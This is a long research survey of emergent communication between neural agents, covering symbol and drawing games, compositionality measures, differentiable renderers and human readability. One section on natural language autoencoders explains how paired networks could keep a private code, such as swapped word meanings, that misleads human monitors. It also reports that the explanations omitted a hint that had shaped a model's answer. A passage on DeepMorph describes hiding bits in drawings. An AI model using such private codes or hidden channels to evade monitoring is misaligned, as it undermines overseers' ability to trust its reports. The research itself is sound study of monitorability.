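Havrylov and Titov compared the two methods in a game with everyday photographs and 127 distractors (chance 0.8%). The sender saw only the target. Both agents used LSTMs, networks that handle a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary. With the straight-through method, the agents succeeded 95.65% of the time on new photographs. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and led to worse codes, except when messages were limited to one symbol. Havrylov and Titov suspect that an unbiased estimate matters more than a steady one in that easy case. Straight-through training was faster when longer messages were allowed, even though there were many more possible messages.

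The messages had some structure, narrowing down the content from left to right. In a code with up to five symbols, symbol 5747 in first position went with pictures of animals, but in third position it matched no recognisable category. Messages beginning 5747 5747 7125 went with a particular type of bear. Havrylov and Titov also tried to make the code more like English by penalising messages that a language model, trained on image captions, found unlikely. This cut the success rate to 52.5%, about what a receiver trained on human captions achieved. The resemblance to English was only statistical, since the penalty did not prevent the word "red" from standing for blue.

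Even after straight-through methods appeared, several studies trained the sender with REINFORCE and the receiver with ordinary gradients. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found this combination the fastest and most stable in preliminary tests. The straight-through method estimates the difference in loss between two symbols from the slope at the sampled symbol. ReinMax, a newer estimator from 2023, averages the slopes at both symbols, which reduces the bias but makes the estimates noisier. In a test in *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026), the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. Two variants of ReinMax from the same paper reduce the noise and outperform it, but Wang and Bui tested them on networks that compress data into discrete codes, not on communication games. A drawing needs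 none of these estimators if the program that turns strokes into pixels is differentiable.

### Compositional codes and tight limits

In a compositional code, the parts of a message and their arrangement fix its meaning, so the code can describe new things. Anyone who knows "purple" and "square" can understand "purple square" without having seen one. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues tested whether agents would develop such a code by themselves.

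Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, the answerer, saw an object, while the other, the questioner, saw only a task, such as "colour and shape", and had to name those two properties of the object. They exchanged single symbols for two rounds, with the questioner going first. Both learned by REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for naming both properties correctly and −10 otherwise. The researchers held out a fifth of the objects, about 13, for testing.

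When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, sometimes several pairs. The agents solved every training round but only 25.6% of rounds with new objects (chance is about 6%), because they had no agreed code for those objects. The researchers then limited the questioner to 3 symbols, one for each property, and the answerer to 12, one for each value, but the agents still didn't use them that way. The questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer used its two symbols together to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so no single symbol had a stable meaning.

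A compositional code appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used a separate symbol to ask about each property. The answerer's symbol 1 meant "blue" after the colour question and "triangle" after the shape question, in either round. With this code the agents solved 74.4% of the rounds with new objects. All three kinds of agent solved every training round, so the reward did not favour a compositional code, just as nothing in Lewis's game favours one signalling system over another.

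### Measuring composition

Kottur and colleagues could read their small codes by eye. For larger codes, researchers usually compute topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, they count the attributes that differ and the fewest symbol insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one message into the other. The score is the rank correlation between the two counts across all pairs. It is 1 if pairs of objects that differ more always have messages that differ more, and about 0 if the counts are unrelated.

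Take four objects and two codes that use the same four messages:

| Object | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | ac | ac |
| Red square | ad | bd |
| Blue circle | bc | bc |
| Blue square | bd | ad |

There are six pairs of objects:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Message distance, code 1 | Message distance, code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
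| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In code 1, the message distances equal the meaning distances, so topographic similarity is 1. In code 2 it is −0.5. A receiver that has learned either code will win every round, because each object has its own message. Code 2 is partly regular despite its negative score. Its second symbol always gives the shape, as in code 1, and only its first symbol is irregular, since "a" means red for circles but blue for squares.

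*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) introduced measures that detect such differences. One of them, positional disentanglement, finds the two attributes about which each position in the message carries the most information. It subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger, then divides by the position's entropy, the total information its symbols can carry. The score is the average over all positions. Code 1 scores 1. Code 2 scores 0.5, because its second position scores 1 and its first scores 0, since the first position on its own carries no information about either attribute.

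### New combinations without composition

Chaabouni and colleagues then asked whether agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations of attribute values. Their sender saw an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver had to name all the values. The researchers trained the agents on 90% of the combinations, tested them on the rest, and considered only agents that had mastered the training set.

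Success with new combinations depended mainly on the size of the world. Agents got none of the new combinations right with two attributes of ten values each, but almost all of them right with 100 values each. The larger number of training examples was not the only reason. The researchers took 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, and trained agents on 90% of them. The success rate on the rest fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%, because in the larger worlds each value appeared with a smaller share of the others. Kottur's world had only 64 objects, so its size may partly explain the poor results there.

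Compositionality, however, hardly predicted success with new combinations. The correlation was significant in only 4 of 141 settings. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, codes with over 98% success on new combinations had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* reports that when researchers directly controlled the codes, a non-compositional code sometimes generalised better than a compositional one.

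The relation does hold in one direction, since 90% of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5 reached a success rate above 80% on new combinations. Compositional codes were also easier for new receivers to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders from 30 games and trained new receivers from scratch for each. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 when the new receiver had the same design as the original and 0.35 when it was a simpler kind of network. Two agents that always play together don't benefit from a code that newcomers can learn easily, which helps to explain why such pairs so rarely develop a compositional one.

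### Needlessly long messages

Human languages tend to have short words for common things, a regularity that the linguist George Zipf described. The 2019 study by Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents would do the same. The sender had 1,000 inputs to name, the most common of which came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could have up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, these were the average lengths, weighted by how often each input came up:

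| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents | 29.4 |

The agents used nearly all the space available and gave the most common inputs the longest messages. The researchers traced this to the receiver. Untrained senders showed no preference for long messages, but untrained receivers formed more distinct internal representations of the long messages that trained senders produce than of English words or the shortest possible code. Because long messages carried no penalty, training favored the ones the receiver could tell apart more easily. Adding a penalty for each symbol led to shorter messages for common inputs, although fewer runs succeeded. Likewise, Qiu and colleagues' sender has a reason to draw less only because each extra step reduces its reward.

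### What the symbols refer to

A code can be short and regular and still refer to things that no person would name. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the two-photo game of Lazaridou and colleagues, with its informed sender. For each network, they measured how similar its representations of each pair of test images were, then correlated these similarities between networks. When the agents saw identical photographs and learned to communicate, the sender's and receiver's similarities correlated at 0.98, but their correlation with the similarities in VGG, the pretrained network that supplied their input, was only 0.33.

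The agents had agreed with each other by moving away from the categories they started with. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in VGG and −0.27 in the sender. The similarity between images of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. On average, images of the same concept became less similar, even though the game never required the agents to tell them apart.

On photographs and on random noise, the agents had these success rates (chance 50%):

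| Training | Identical photographs | Different photographs of the same concepts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs of the same concepts | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Showing the agents different photographs did not prevent this, although Lazaridou and colleagues had hoped it would encourage the agents to use concepts. It also made the game much harder to learn. With different photographs, 19 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 96 when the photographs were identical. On noise images, swapping the target and distractor changed the sender's preferred symbol in over 99% of cases. The symbols apparently expressed a comparison, like "the brighter one", rather than describing an object.

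This result does not hold for such games in general, since the agents that Dessì and colleagues later trained on altered copies failed on noise.

### Signalling without listening

A message can correlate with what the sender knows and still have no effect on the receiver. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. In their experiment, two agents could exchange messages before each chose an action. Both agents could see the pay-offs, which were drawn at random each round.

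An agent's messages can match its next action without influencing the other agent. In games with two actions per agent, the measured dependence between messages and actions was 0.202, far from the value for random messages. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, so that messages could not help, the dependence was still 0.198. It arose because the same network layers fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. When each choice had its own network, the dependence fell to 0.028. The researchers also changed the messages and measured the effect on the receiving agent's choice, which hardly changed in 89% of the games.

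Switching off the channel is also an unreliable test. Networks can fail on any unfamiliar input, so performance may drop only because a blank message is unusual. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that a channel may help agents learn just by giving them a bigger network. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and watching the receiver's behaviour.

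In a referential game this problem is smaller, because the receiver has little other information to use, and Lowe and colleagues accept the success rate as an adequate measure there. The problem returns when researchers ask what a part of a message means. Chaabouni and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by shuffling some positions in the messages and leaving others intact. In one three-symbol code, the receiver could name 89% of the first attribute's values from the last symbol alone and 68% of the second attribute's values from the middle symbol alone. The first symbol was useless by itself but resolved cases that the other two left unclear. The same test works for drawings, by removing strokes and checking whether the receiver's choice changes.

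### Decoding messages automatically

Most of this early work relied on people looking at messages beside pictures. Researchers have since tried to automate it. Levy and colleagues treated messages as text in an unknown language and applied a translation method that needs no paired examples, a first according to them. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for rules directly:

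1. Group the messages by a property of the image, such as the shape it shows.
2. In each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions are constant together, record the combination.
4. Discard positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since these distinguish nothing.

They tried this on drawings of two shapes in some spatial relation and on photographs of people, animals and round objects. They report that it found patterns tied to particular properties.

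The algorithm would find both rules of toy code 1 above. In code 2 it would find that the second symbol gives the shape, but it would miss the first symbol's rule unless the researcher had grouped the red circle with the blue square. The method can therefore only find meanings the researcher has already listed. It also compares messages with images rather than with the receiver's choices, so in Lowe's terms it detects signalling, not listening.

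### Agents that see differently

Most of the agents described so far used the same kind of vision network, and usually the same pretrained one. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave two agents different vision networks, kept these fixed, and randomly initialized everything that handled messages. Messages had up to five symbols from a vocabulary of 100.

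The agents have no shared reward. Both see altered versions of the same photograph, and one proposes a message. The other compares it with a message of its own by asking how well each fits what its own vision network reports. If the proposal fits at least as well, it accepts. If the proposal fits half as well, it accepts half of the time. It then learns from whichever message it kept, and the roles alternate. The researchers tested how well one agent's messages worked for the other, with ten options to choose from (chance 10%):

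| Vision networks | Similarity of the two | Right message for a photograph | Right photograph for a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller versions of one design | 0.42 | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| Two different designs | 0.07 | 59.0% | 35.5% |

The last column is the better guide and is closer to a referential game. In a control with the larger and smaller versions, agents that accepted proposals at random found the right message 47.8% of the time, but the right photograph only 10.0% of the time.

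Agents with the larger and smaller versions shared 39% fewer messages than identical agents, though each message covered a similarly narrow range of images. Agents with two different designs shared even fewer messages, which were much vaguer and reflected one agent's vision more than the other's. Without the acceptance rule, agents accepted every proposal and the code collapsed to three or four distinct messages, compared with about 90 with the rule. The researchers ran each condition only three times, so the finer differences are uncertain, but the overall decline in shared messages as vision became less similar is large. This suggests that some of the success in earlier games came from giving both agents the same vision.

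### Explanations trained by reconstruction

Agents can now start with fluent English, so the question of what their messages mean now applies to English too. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of networks meant to make a language model's inner workings readable. One network, the verbaliser, takes an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, and writes an English explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the explanation. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that this is a reconstruction game with the verbaliser as sender. A person who uses the explanations to check on the model plays a different game, in which they must distinguish a true account of the model from false ones.

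Denamganaï proves that no score in the reconstruction game guarantees success in the checking game. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "hostile" and "friendly" in every explanation and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstruction is as good as before, but a human reader now believes the opposite of the truth. A bystander who knew only the original lantern code would be misled in the same way if Revere and the sexton swapped the meanings of their signals.

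Denamganaï then tested the autoencoders of two models, Qwen2.5-7B on 96 real conversations and Gemma-3-12B on 93. For each conversation, a generator wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. A monitor ranked the accounts using the explanation, the activation or the full transcript. The score is 0% if the monitor does no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% if it always ranks the true account first.

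Monitors for Qwen identified which conversation an account came from with scores of 58% to 74%. Against the false rivals, a language model that read the explanations scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same monitor scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts.

Swapped words do not seem to be the main cause here, though they are possible in principle. For Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser read its explanations as well as the verbaliser's own training partner did. Gemma's explanations showed some signs of a private code, but neither model's explanations separated true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which scores each explanation against a single activation and never against rivals, so the verbaliser is not rewarded for including details that would rule the rivals out.

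These accounts were about things anyone could check in the transcript. In another test, the prompt contained a hint, and the transcript could not show whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

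## The canvas as a channel: strokes, rendering and learning

People can't tell what an arbitrary symbol such as 5747 means by looking at it. For this reason, Mihai (2022) proposed drawing as a channel in *Emergent Visual Communication*, on the view that people can interpret a drawing more directly than a string of symbols. Drawing also changes what the two networks have to learn and allows ways of training the sender that symbols do not.

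### A game with nothing but a canvas

Qiu and colleagues define the strictest version, the canvas-only game. The sender sees one photograph, and the receiver sees several others, one of which shows the same kind of thing. Neither player sees the other's images. They share only a canvas, which starts blank and which only the sender can mark, so the sender can't point at a photograph or give its position in a list.

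In their game the sender draws five strokes per step, each a curve defined by six numbers between 0 and 1. After each step the receiver picks a photograph or waits. The game lasts at most seven steps, so a full canvas holds 35 strokes, or 210 numbers. The receiver chooses using a softmax over the photographs and the option to wait. It scores each photograph by comparing it with the current canvas, and scores waiting by comparing the current canvas with the previous one. The receiver will therefore probably wait if the canvas is more like its previous state than like any photograph.

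Unlike symbols, strokes vary continuously. A small change in a stroke's numbers gives a slightly different line, whereas symbol 17 is no closer to symbol 18 than to symbol 90. A network can therefore improve a drawing gradually, and similar things can easily get similar drawings. Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues (2020), in *From Language Games to Drawing Games*, treat this regularity as what makes a way of drawing useful. A triangle can be drawn as an outline, as a circle at each corner, or as three lines from a central point with the lengths of its sides. Most people would need the last method explained, but they could then read any triangle drawn that way. If every triangle got a random mark, no explanation would help with a new triangle.

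Drawings also differ from strings in having a layout rather than an order. With the straight lines that Mihai and Hare use in their drawing game, the canvas is the same whatever order the sender lists the lines in and whichever end of each line it lists first. For 20 lines, about 2.6 × 10^24 different lists of numbers give the same picture (20! orders times 2^20 ways to swap the ends). The receiver gets the lines' positions instead of their order, and one line can be above another, touch it or cross it.

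Drawings also differ from symbols in how the receiver processes them. A new symbol is only an index, and the receiver must learn from scratch how to use it. In Mihai and Hare's game, the drawing goes through the same pretrained vision network, VGG, as the photographs, so a drawn wheel may already share some features with a photographed wheel before the first round. Fernando and colleagues consider this the critical difference between drawing games and language games, because the viewer already has a working visual system.

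However, this advantage depends on the design. In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), the receiver has separate, randomly initialized networks for drawings and photographs. It therefore starts with no link between a drawn wheel and a photographed one, so for this receiver the drawings are closer to an unknown script.

### Why an ordinary renderer blocks learning

The sender produces numbers and the receiver needs pixels, so every drawing game includes a renderer. *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) explains why an ordinary renderer hinders training, using the example of a single point on a row of pixels. The simplest renderer fills pixel 3 when the point is at 3.4, and still fills pixel 3 when the point moves to 3.5. The mark jumps to the next pixel only when the point reaches 4. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which is the same difficulty as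 with symbols.

Anti-aliasing, the usual way of smoothing jagged edges on a screen, helps only a little. It shades the two nearest pixels according to how close the point is to each, so a point at 3.4 gives pixel 3 a value of 0.9 and pixel 2 a value of 0.1. Small movements of the point change these two pixels, but all the others still have a gradient of zero. If the receiver needs a mark ten pixels away, the sender gets no gradient toward it.

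Earlier researchers got around this in two ways. Some left the renderer as it was and trained the drawer by reinforcement learning. Others trained an extra neural network to imitate the renderer and passed gradients through that network, as Qiu and colleagues do. According to Mihai and Hare, the drawback of the second approach is that every kind of stroke requires training a new network.

### Learning from reward alone

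Reinforcement learning works for strokes much as REINFORCE does for symbols, and it needs nothing from the renderer except a finished picture.

Verma and Dhar trained both players of their brushstroke game in this way and treated the renderer as a black box. At each step the sender received its view of the target (or of all three candidates) and the canvas so far, then produced one brushstroke, up to a total of two. Because brushstrokes can vary in many ways, Verma and Dhar used proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps each update small so that one lucky drawing can't change the sender's behaviour too much. The receiver examined the canvas with a network pretrained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, which they chose to encourage strokes like those in handwriting.

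The players learned to coordinate whether or not the sender saw the distractors. The sender that saw only the target drew consistent marks for each class, since the average drawing of a class was more than three times as sharp as the average of all drawings. Verma and Dhar compare the two senders' codes to types of human writing, one built from signs for words and the other from signs for ideas, but two strokes and ten classes are weak evidence for that comparison. Nothing in the game favoured drawings that look like their objects, and pretraining on alphabets probably favoured marks that look like letters.

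Fernando and colleagues looked for rewards that would make a drawer produce likenesses. They trained it with advantage actor-critic, in which the drawer also learns to estimate its expected reward and uses the estimate as a baseline. In most of their games, the scene was only a yellow circle in one of several positions. In one game, a second agent saw the drawing and a scene of its own, and judged whether its scene matched the drawer's. In another, a network tried to rebuild the scene from the drawing. Both viewers learned together with the drawer, so they could adapt to whatever it drew.

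A third game replaced the learning viewer with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder had been trained on scenes but never on drawings. The drawer could do well only if this network rebuilt the right scene from the drawing. Of all the losses the researchers tried in these games, only this game's loss gave the drawings any tendency to resemble the scenes. This was a preliminary study in a toy world, but the result makes sense, because the drawer has to do all the adapting when the viewer can't adapt.

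However, a fixed viewer does not by itself make the drawer depict what it sees. In a harder game, the drawer saw a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and placed coloured circles on a canvas. Its reward was high when a pretrained classifier assigned the drawing to the photograph's class. Because the reward depended only on the class, the drawer lost no reward by ignoring the photograph. It learned one picture for the class and couldn't draw anything from a class it had not trained on. A referential game with several photographs of the same kind among the candidates would have penalised this.

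The general weakness of this approach is that the sender gets a single reward for a whole drawing. If a drawing of 20 lines fails, the reward doesn't show which of the 80 numbers the sender should change, or in which direction.

### A renderer with a slope

Mihai and Hare solve the problem at its source by giving every pixel a value that depends smoothly on its distance from the line. Suppose a line runs from point s to point e, and n is the centre of a pixel. The first step is to find the point on the line that is nearest to the pixel:

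m = e − s

t = ((n − s) · m) / (m · m)

Here t measures how far along the line the nearest point lies, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If t comes out below 0, the nearest point is s, and if it comes out above 1, it is e. Otherwise it is s + t·m. With D as the distance from the pixel to that point, the strength of the mark at the pixel is

R = exp(−D²/σ²)

and the finished canvas combines all the lines by multiplication:

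canvas = (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − R₂₀)

A value of 1 is white and 0 is black. If a pixel lies exactly on any line, one factor is 0 and the pixel is black, regardless of the other lines. If two lines each have R = 0.37 at a pixel, its value is 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.40, a mid-grey darker than either line would produce alone.

In the drawing game, the canvas runs from −1 to 1 in both directions and Mihai and Hare set σ² to 0.0005. On a canvas of 96 by 96 pixels, a pixel is about 0.021 wide, which gives these values:

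| Distance from the line | In pixels | R | Gain in R if the line moves 0.001 closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.022 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 0.007 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.000000002 | less than a billionth |

Suppose the receiver would score the target higher if a certain pixel were darker, and the nearest line passes 0.022 away from it. Moving the line 0.01 closer raises R at that pixel from about 0.37 to about 0.74. The gradient reflects this effect and divides it between the two ends of the line. If the nearest point is three quarters of the way from s to e, then e gets three quarters of the gradient and s gets one quarter. The program adds up these contributions over all the pixels and passes the total back to the sender's parameters.

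The table also shows the main limitation: the gradient fades quickly with distance. A pixel five pixels away from a line has practically no influence on it. Beyond a distance of about 0.23, roughly a ninth of the canvas's width, 32-bit arithmetic rounds R to zero and the influence disappears. A line on the left of the canvas therefore gets no gradient from a place on the right where it would be useful. It can only get there through a series of small moves, each of which has to be an improvement.

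A larger σ would extend the reach but also make the lines thicker and blurrier, at least during training; afterwards, the user can switch to an ordinary renderer. Mihai and Hare show that σ is about 0.55 times the line's thickness, so the lines in the game are about 0.04 thick, or two pixels. Where one line has already made a pixel black, a second line gets no gradient from that pixel, because the product stays at 0 whatever the second line does.

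Training can also settle on a drawing that no small change improves, although a quite different drawing would be better. Memory use is another problem, because the program has to compute the distance from every pixel to every line. For 100 drawings of 20 lines on a 96-pixel canvas, that is more than 18 million distances.

Despite these problems, the renderer works well in tests outside any game. Mihai and Hare trained networks to look at a handwritten digit and redraw it, without examples of how people move a pen. A classifier trained only on the original digits recognised 94.1% of the digits redrawn with five straight lines and 96.4% of those redrawn with a more flexible set of curves. It recognised 98.6% of the originals. On larger images of digits, their best model reached 98.3%, compared with 97.8% for StrokeNet, an earlier system that used a trained imitation of a renderer.

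In the drawing game, the gradient starts at the receiver's loss and passes back through the receiver, the VGG network, the canvas and the renderer to the sender. VGG's weights are frozen, but gradients still pass through it. The sender reduces the photograph to 64 numbers, and a small network turns these into the 80 end-point coordinates. After every batch of games, the gradient gives the direction in which to move each coordinate to reduce the loss.

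Qiu and colleagues combine this approach with reinforcement learning. Their receiver chooses from so few options that the program can calculate the average reward exactly. That average changes smoothly with the canvas, so the gradient can pass through the renderer to the strokes. Another network estimates how much reward to expect if the drawing continues. When they replaced this method with REINFORCE, training took much longer to converge, and round length varied widely with a reward decay of 0.95 per step. This comparison is the best direct evidence that the smooth canvas is worth using, although it comes from one game with one set of images.

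### Drawing by climbing one's own score

Karch, Lemesle and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Multimodal Learning for Emergence of Graphical Sensory-Motor Communication*, use the same renderer but never pass a gradient from one agent to the other. They call their method CURVES and their version of the task the Graphical Referential Game. Each agent has one network for objects and one for drawings, which both produce lists of 32 numbers. The agent's score for a drawing and an object is the cosine similarity of the two lists, a dot product after scaling them to the same length. A round then goes as follows:

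1. The sender starts with a random set of 20 numbers that control a simulated pen. The pen follows a path of ten points, and the renderer turns the path into a picture of 52 by 52 pixels.
2. The sender adjusts the 20 numbers, step by step, to raise its own score for the drawing and the target. It takes 100 steps and works from 64 random starting points at once, because a single search easily gets stuck.
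3. The receiver scores the drawing against every candidate with its own networks and picks the highest.
4. The sender points to the object it meant.

The agents play one game for each candidate before they learn. Each agent then scores every drawing against every object, raising the scores of pairs that belong together and lowering the rest, much as SimCLR does with altered copies of photographs. The receiver always reinforces the correct pair, since the sender has pointed it out. The sender instead strengthens a pairing after a success and weakens it after a failure, relative to its average success so far. The agents regularly swap roles.

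The objects combine five basic features. In the simple version, an agent receives a list showing which features are present. In the visual versions, each feature is a handwritten digit placed at random on a grid, and the two agents see either identical images or different images of the same digits. The agents trained only on objects with a single feature and learned to name all of them without error.

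Karch and colleagues then tested them on objects with two features, using all ten possible pairs as candidates. Random choice would succeed 10% of the time, and a drawing that conveyed only one feature would succeed 25% of the time, because four of the ten pairs contain any given feature.

| What the agents see | Two agents | One agent in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of features | 99% | over 99% |
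| Identical digit images | 57% | 86% |
| Different digit images | 39% | 43% |

All the results are above 25%, so the drawings carried some information about both features. The last column helps locate the errors. With identical images, an agent understood its own new drawings much better than its partner did. The two agents had agreed on the signs they practised, but their networks still differed in ways that affected new ones. With different images, an agent had almost as much trouble with its own drawings as with its partner's, so most of the difficulty must have come from the varying images. Letting the sender consider the other candidates as it drew made almost no difference.

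The drawings for single features settled into five distinct signs that both agents used. Karch and colleagues describe these signs as completely arbitrary, because nothing in the method pushes the drawings to resemble what they stand for. The drawings for pairs of features did not visibly combine the signs for their parts. By the researchers' measure of shape, the new drawings for 3 of the 10 pairs were no closer to the signs for their two features than drawings of other pairs were. This fits Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that agents using symbols could also describe new combinations without a compositional code.

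The researchers also removed the simulated pen and let agents optimise the picture's pixels directly. Success barely changed (96%, 55% and 41% on the new pairs), but the signs had no recognisable structure. Strokes evidently make the code easier for people to study, but the agents did not need them to win.

### Two agents or one network

Mihai and Hare train the sender, renderer and receiver as one chain of calculations, adjusting its trainable parts to reduce a single loss. One could object that this is a single network with a picture in the middle, rather than two agents that have to find out what the other understands. During training, the sender receives information about how the receiver's error would change if each pixel were slightly darker, which no human partner could provide. Someone drawing for a friend sees only the friend's guesses and perhaps their expression.

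Karch and colleagues mention this gradient as one of the differences between the two methods and call their own approach decentralised. The objection applies equally to symbol agents trained with Gumbel-softmax, since the receiver's gradient reaches the sender there too. A sender that receives pixel-level gradients from one receiver might also learn drawings that work only for that receiver.

Kim's results show that this happens. Kim trained 16 agents separately, each with a sender network and a receiver network that practised only with each other, and passed the gradient through the renderer that Mihai and Hare used. Training continued until the pairs succeeded 95% of the time with handwritten digits and 60% of the time with small photographs. When Kim paired senders with the receivers of other agents, the success rate fell to 22.9% for digits and 15.7% for photographs, where chance is 10%.

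The first reply is that the shared gradient exists only during training. In a test game the receiver gets only a picture from the sender, so the picture must contain whatever identifies the target. Training is a way to find a good pair of strategies, and how the players found them doesn't affect whether they form a signalling system.

Private codes also arise without shared gradients. Kottur and colleagues trained their agents with REINFORCE, and the agents still gave each object an arbitrary pair of symbols. Kim kept shared gradients but gave each agent more partners, which made the drawings far more useful to unfamiliar partners. This suggests that training agents in isolated pairs does more harm than sharing gradients.

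CURVES shows that agents can come to share signs without passing gradients between them. However, its world had only five features, the sender pointed to the right answer after every game, and each drawing took a 100-step search. Nobody has shown that the method would work with 100 varied photographs.

The objection is therefore strongest when these games are used as a model of how people first came to share signs, because people had no access to each other's gradients. It is much weaker when the question is what a drawing can convey or whether a person can read it.

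### Room to spare

A single line can convey more than enough information to identify one of 100 candidates, which takes 6.6 bits. If the line must join two different points on an 8 by 8 grid, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible lines, and choosing one conveys log2 2,016, or about 11 bits. Even a 4 by 4 grid would be enough, with 120 lines and 6.9 bits. On a 96-pixel canvas, neighbouring points of the larger grid are about 14 pixels apart and the lines are two pixels thick, so the receiver should have little trouble distinguishing them.

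The 6.6 bits are enough only if the sender sees the distractors, but one line can usually identify the target even if it doesn't. If the two agents sort all possible photographs into 2,016 equally common groups and assign one line to each, the receiver has to guess only when a distractor belongs to the target's group. With 99 random distractors, it would pick the right photograph about 98% of the time, compared with 30% for the 31-message code of the 2018 symbol game.

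With 20 lines, the grid alone allows about 158 bits per drawing, or slightly less because some combinations of lines overlap and look the same.

None of these lines has to look like anything. One end of a line could stand for the photograph's brightness and the other for its main colour, and a receiver that had learned the rule would win. The reward in a referential game depends only on the receiver's choice, so a code like this can be rewarded as highly as recognisable drawings. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that the drawings resemble their objects.

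In Mihai and Hare's game with 99 distractors, agents that could make only ten dots on the canvas succeeded 75% of the time (chance was 1%), although the dots meant nothing to a human observer. With 100 dots, the outlines of objects began to appear, but success fell to 66%. When the researchers pushed every drawing to look like the same picture of a dog, the agents could still use the drawings to tell celebrities' faces apart, though less reliably than before. The information identifying each face must have been in small differences between the drawings and the dog picture.

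*DeepMorph* (2020) deliberately uses this kind of spare room to hide strings of bits in vector drawings. One network adjusts the shapes in a drawing to encode the bits, and another recovers them from the picture. The networks train together through a soft renderer much like Mihai and Hare's, which shades each shape according to the distance from its edge.

If drawings in these games resemble their objects, the cause must be something other than the need to win. In the work so far, it has been a design choice. Fernando and colleagues used a viewer that had never adapted to drawings, Mihai and Hare added a second loss that rewards likeness, and Qiu and colleagues started from a sender that had already learned to copy human sketches.

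## Whether people can read the drawings

One reason to give agents a canvas is the hope that people can follow what passes between them. Mihai and Hare call sketching "potentially self-explainable" and recall that people drew pictures long before they could write. Their case for drawing has three steps:

1. The agents' drawings resemble the things they stand for.
2. People recognise things in drawings because the drawings resemble them.
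3. So people can read what the agents draw.

The reward in a referential game doesn't encourage drawings to look like the objects they depict, and a network may measure resemblances that people can't see. A person could also recognise the object but miss the message, if the message is about more than the object. Mihai and Hare gathered evidence on these problems in *Learning to Draw* and a follow-up study, partly by having people play the receiver.

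### Three games on one canvas

In every version of the game, both agents process images with the same frozen VGG network, and the sender normally draws 20 straight lines. Most of the photographs come from STL-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes.

In the random game, the program picks the target and 99 distractors from the whole collection, so about nine or ten of the distractors show the same kind of thing as the target. In the two class games, every candidate comes from a different class. The sender and receiver see the same photograph of the target in one class game and different photographs of the same class in the other. These are Mihai and Hare's success rates, averaged over ten training runs:

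| Game | Candidates | Chance | Game loss only | Game loss and perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 100 | 1% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Class game, same photograph | 10 | 10% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Class game, different photographs | 10 | 10% | 82.7% | 81.1% |

The perceptual loss is an extra term that rewards likeness. Even without it, the agents win far more often than chance.

Mihai and Hare compare the higher rates in the class games with an experiment in which people also did better when the candidates were of different kinds. But STL-10 has only ten classes, so the class games had 10 candidates and the random game had 100. With the game loss only, the receiver gains more information about the target in the random game (about 3.9 bits) than in the class game with the same photograph (about 2.9) or the one with different photographs (about 2.1).

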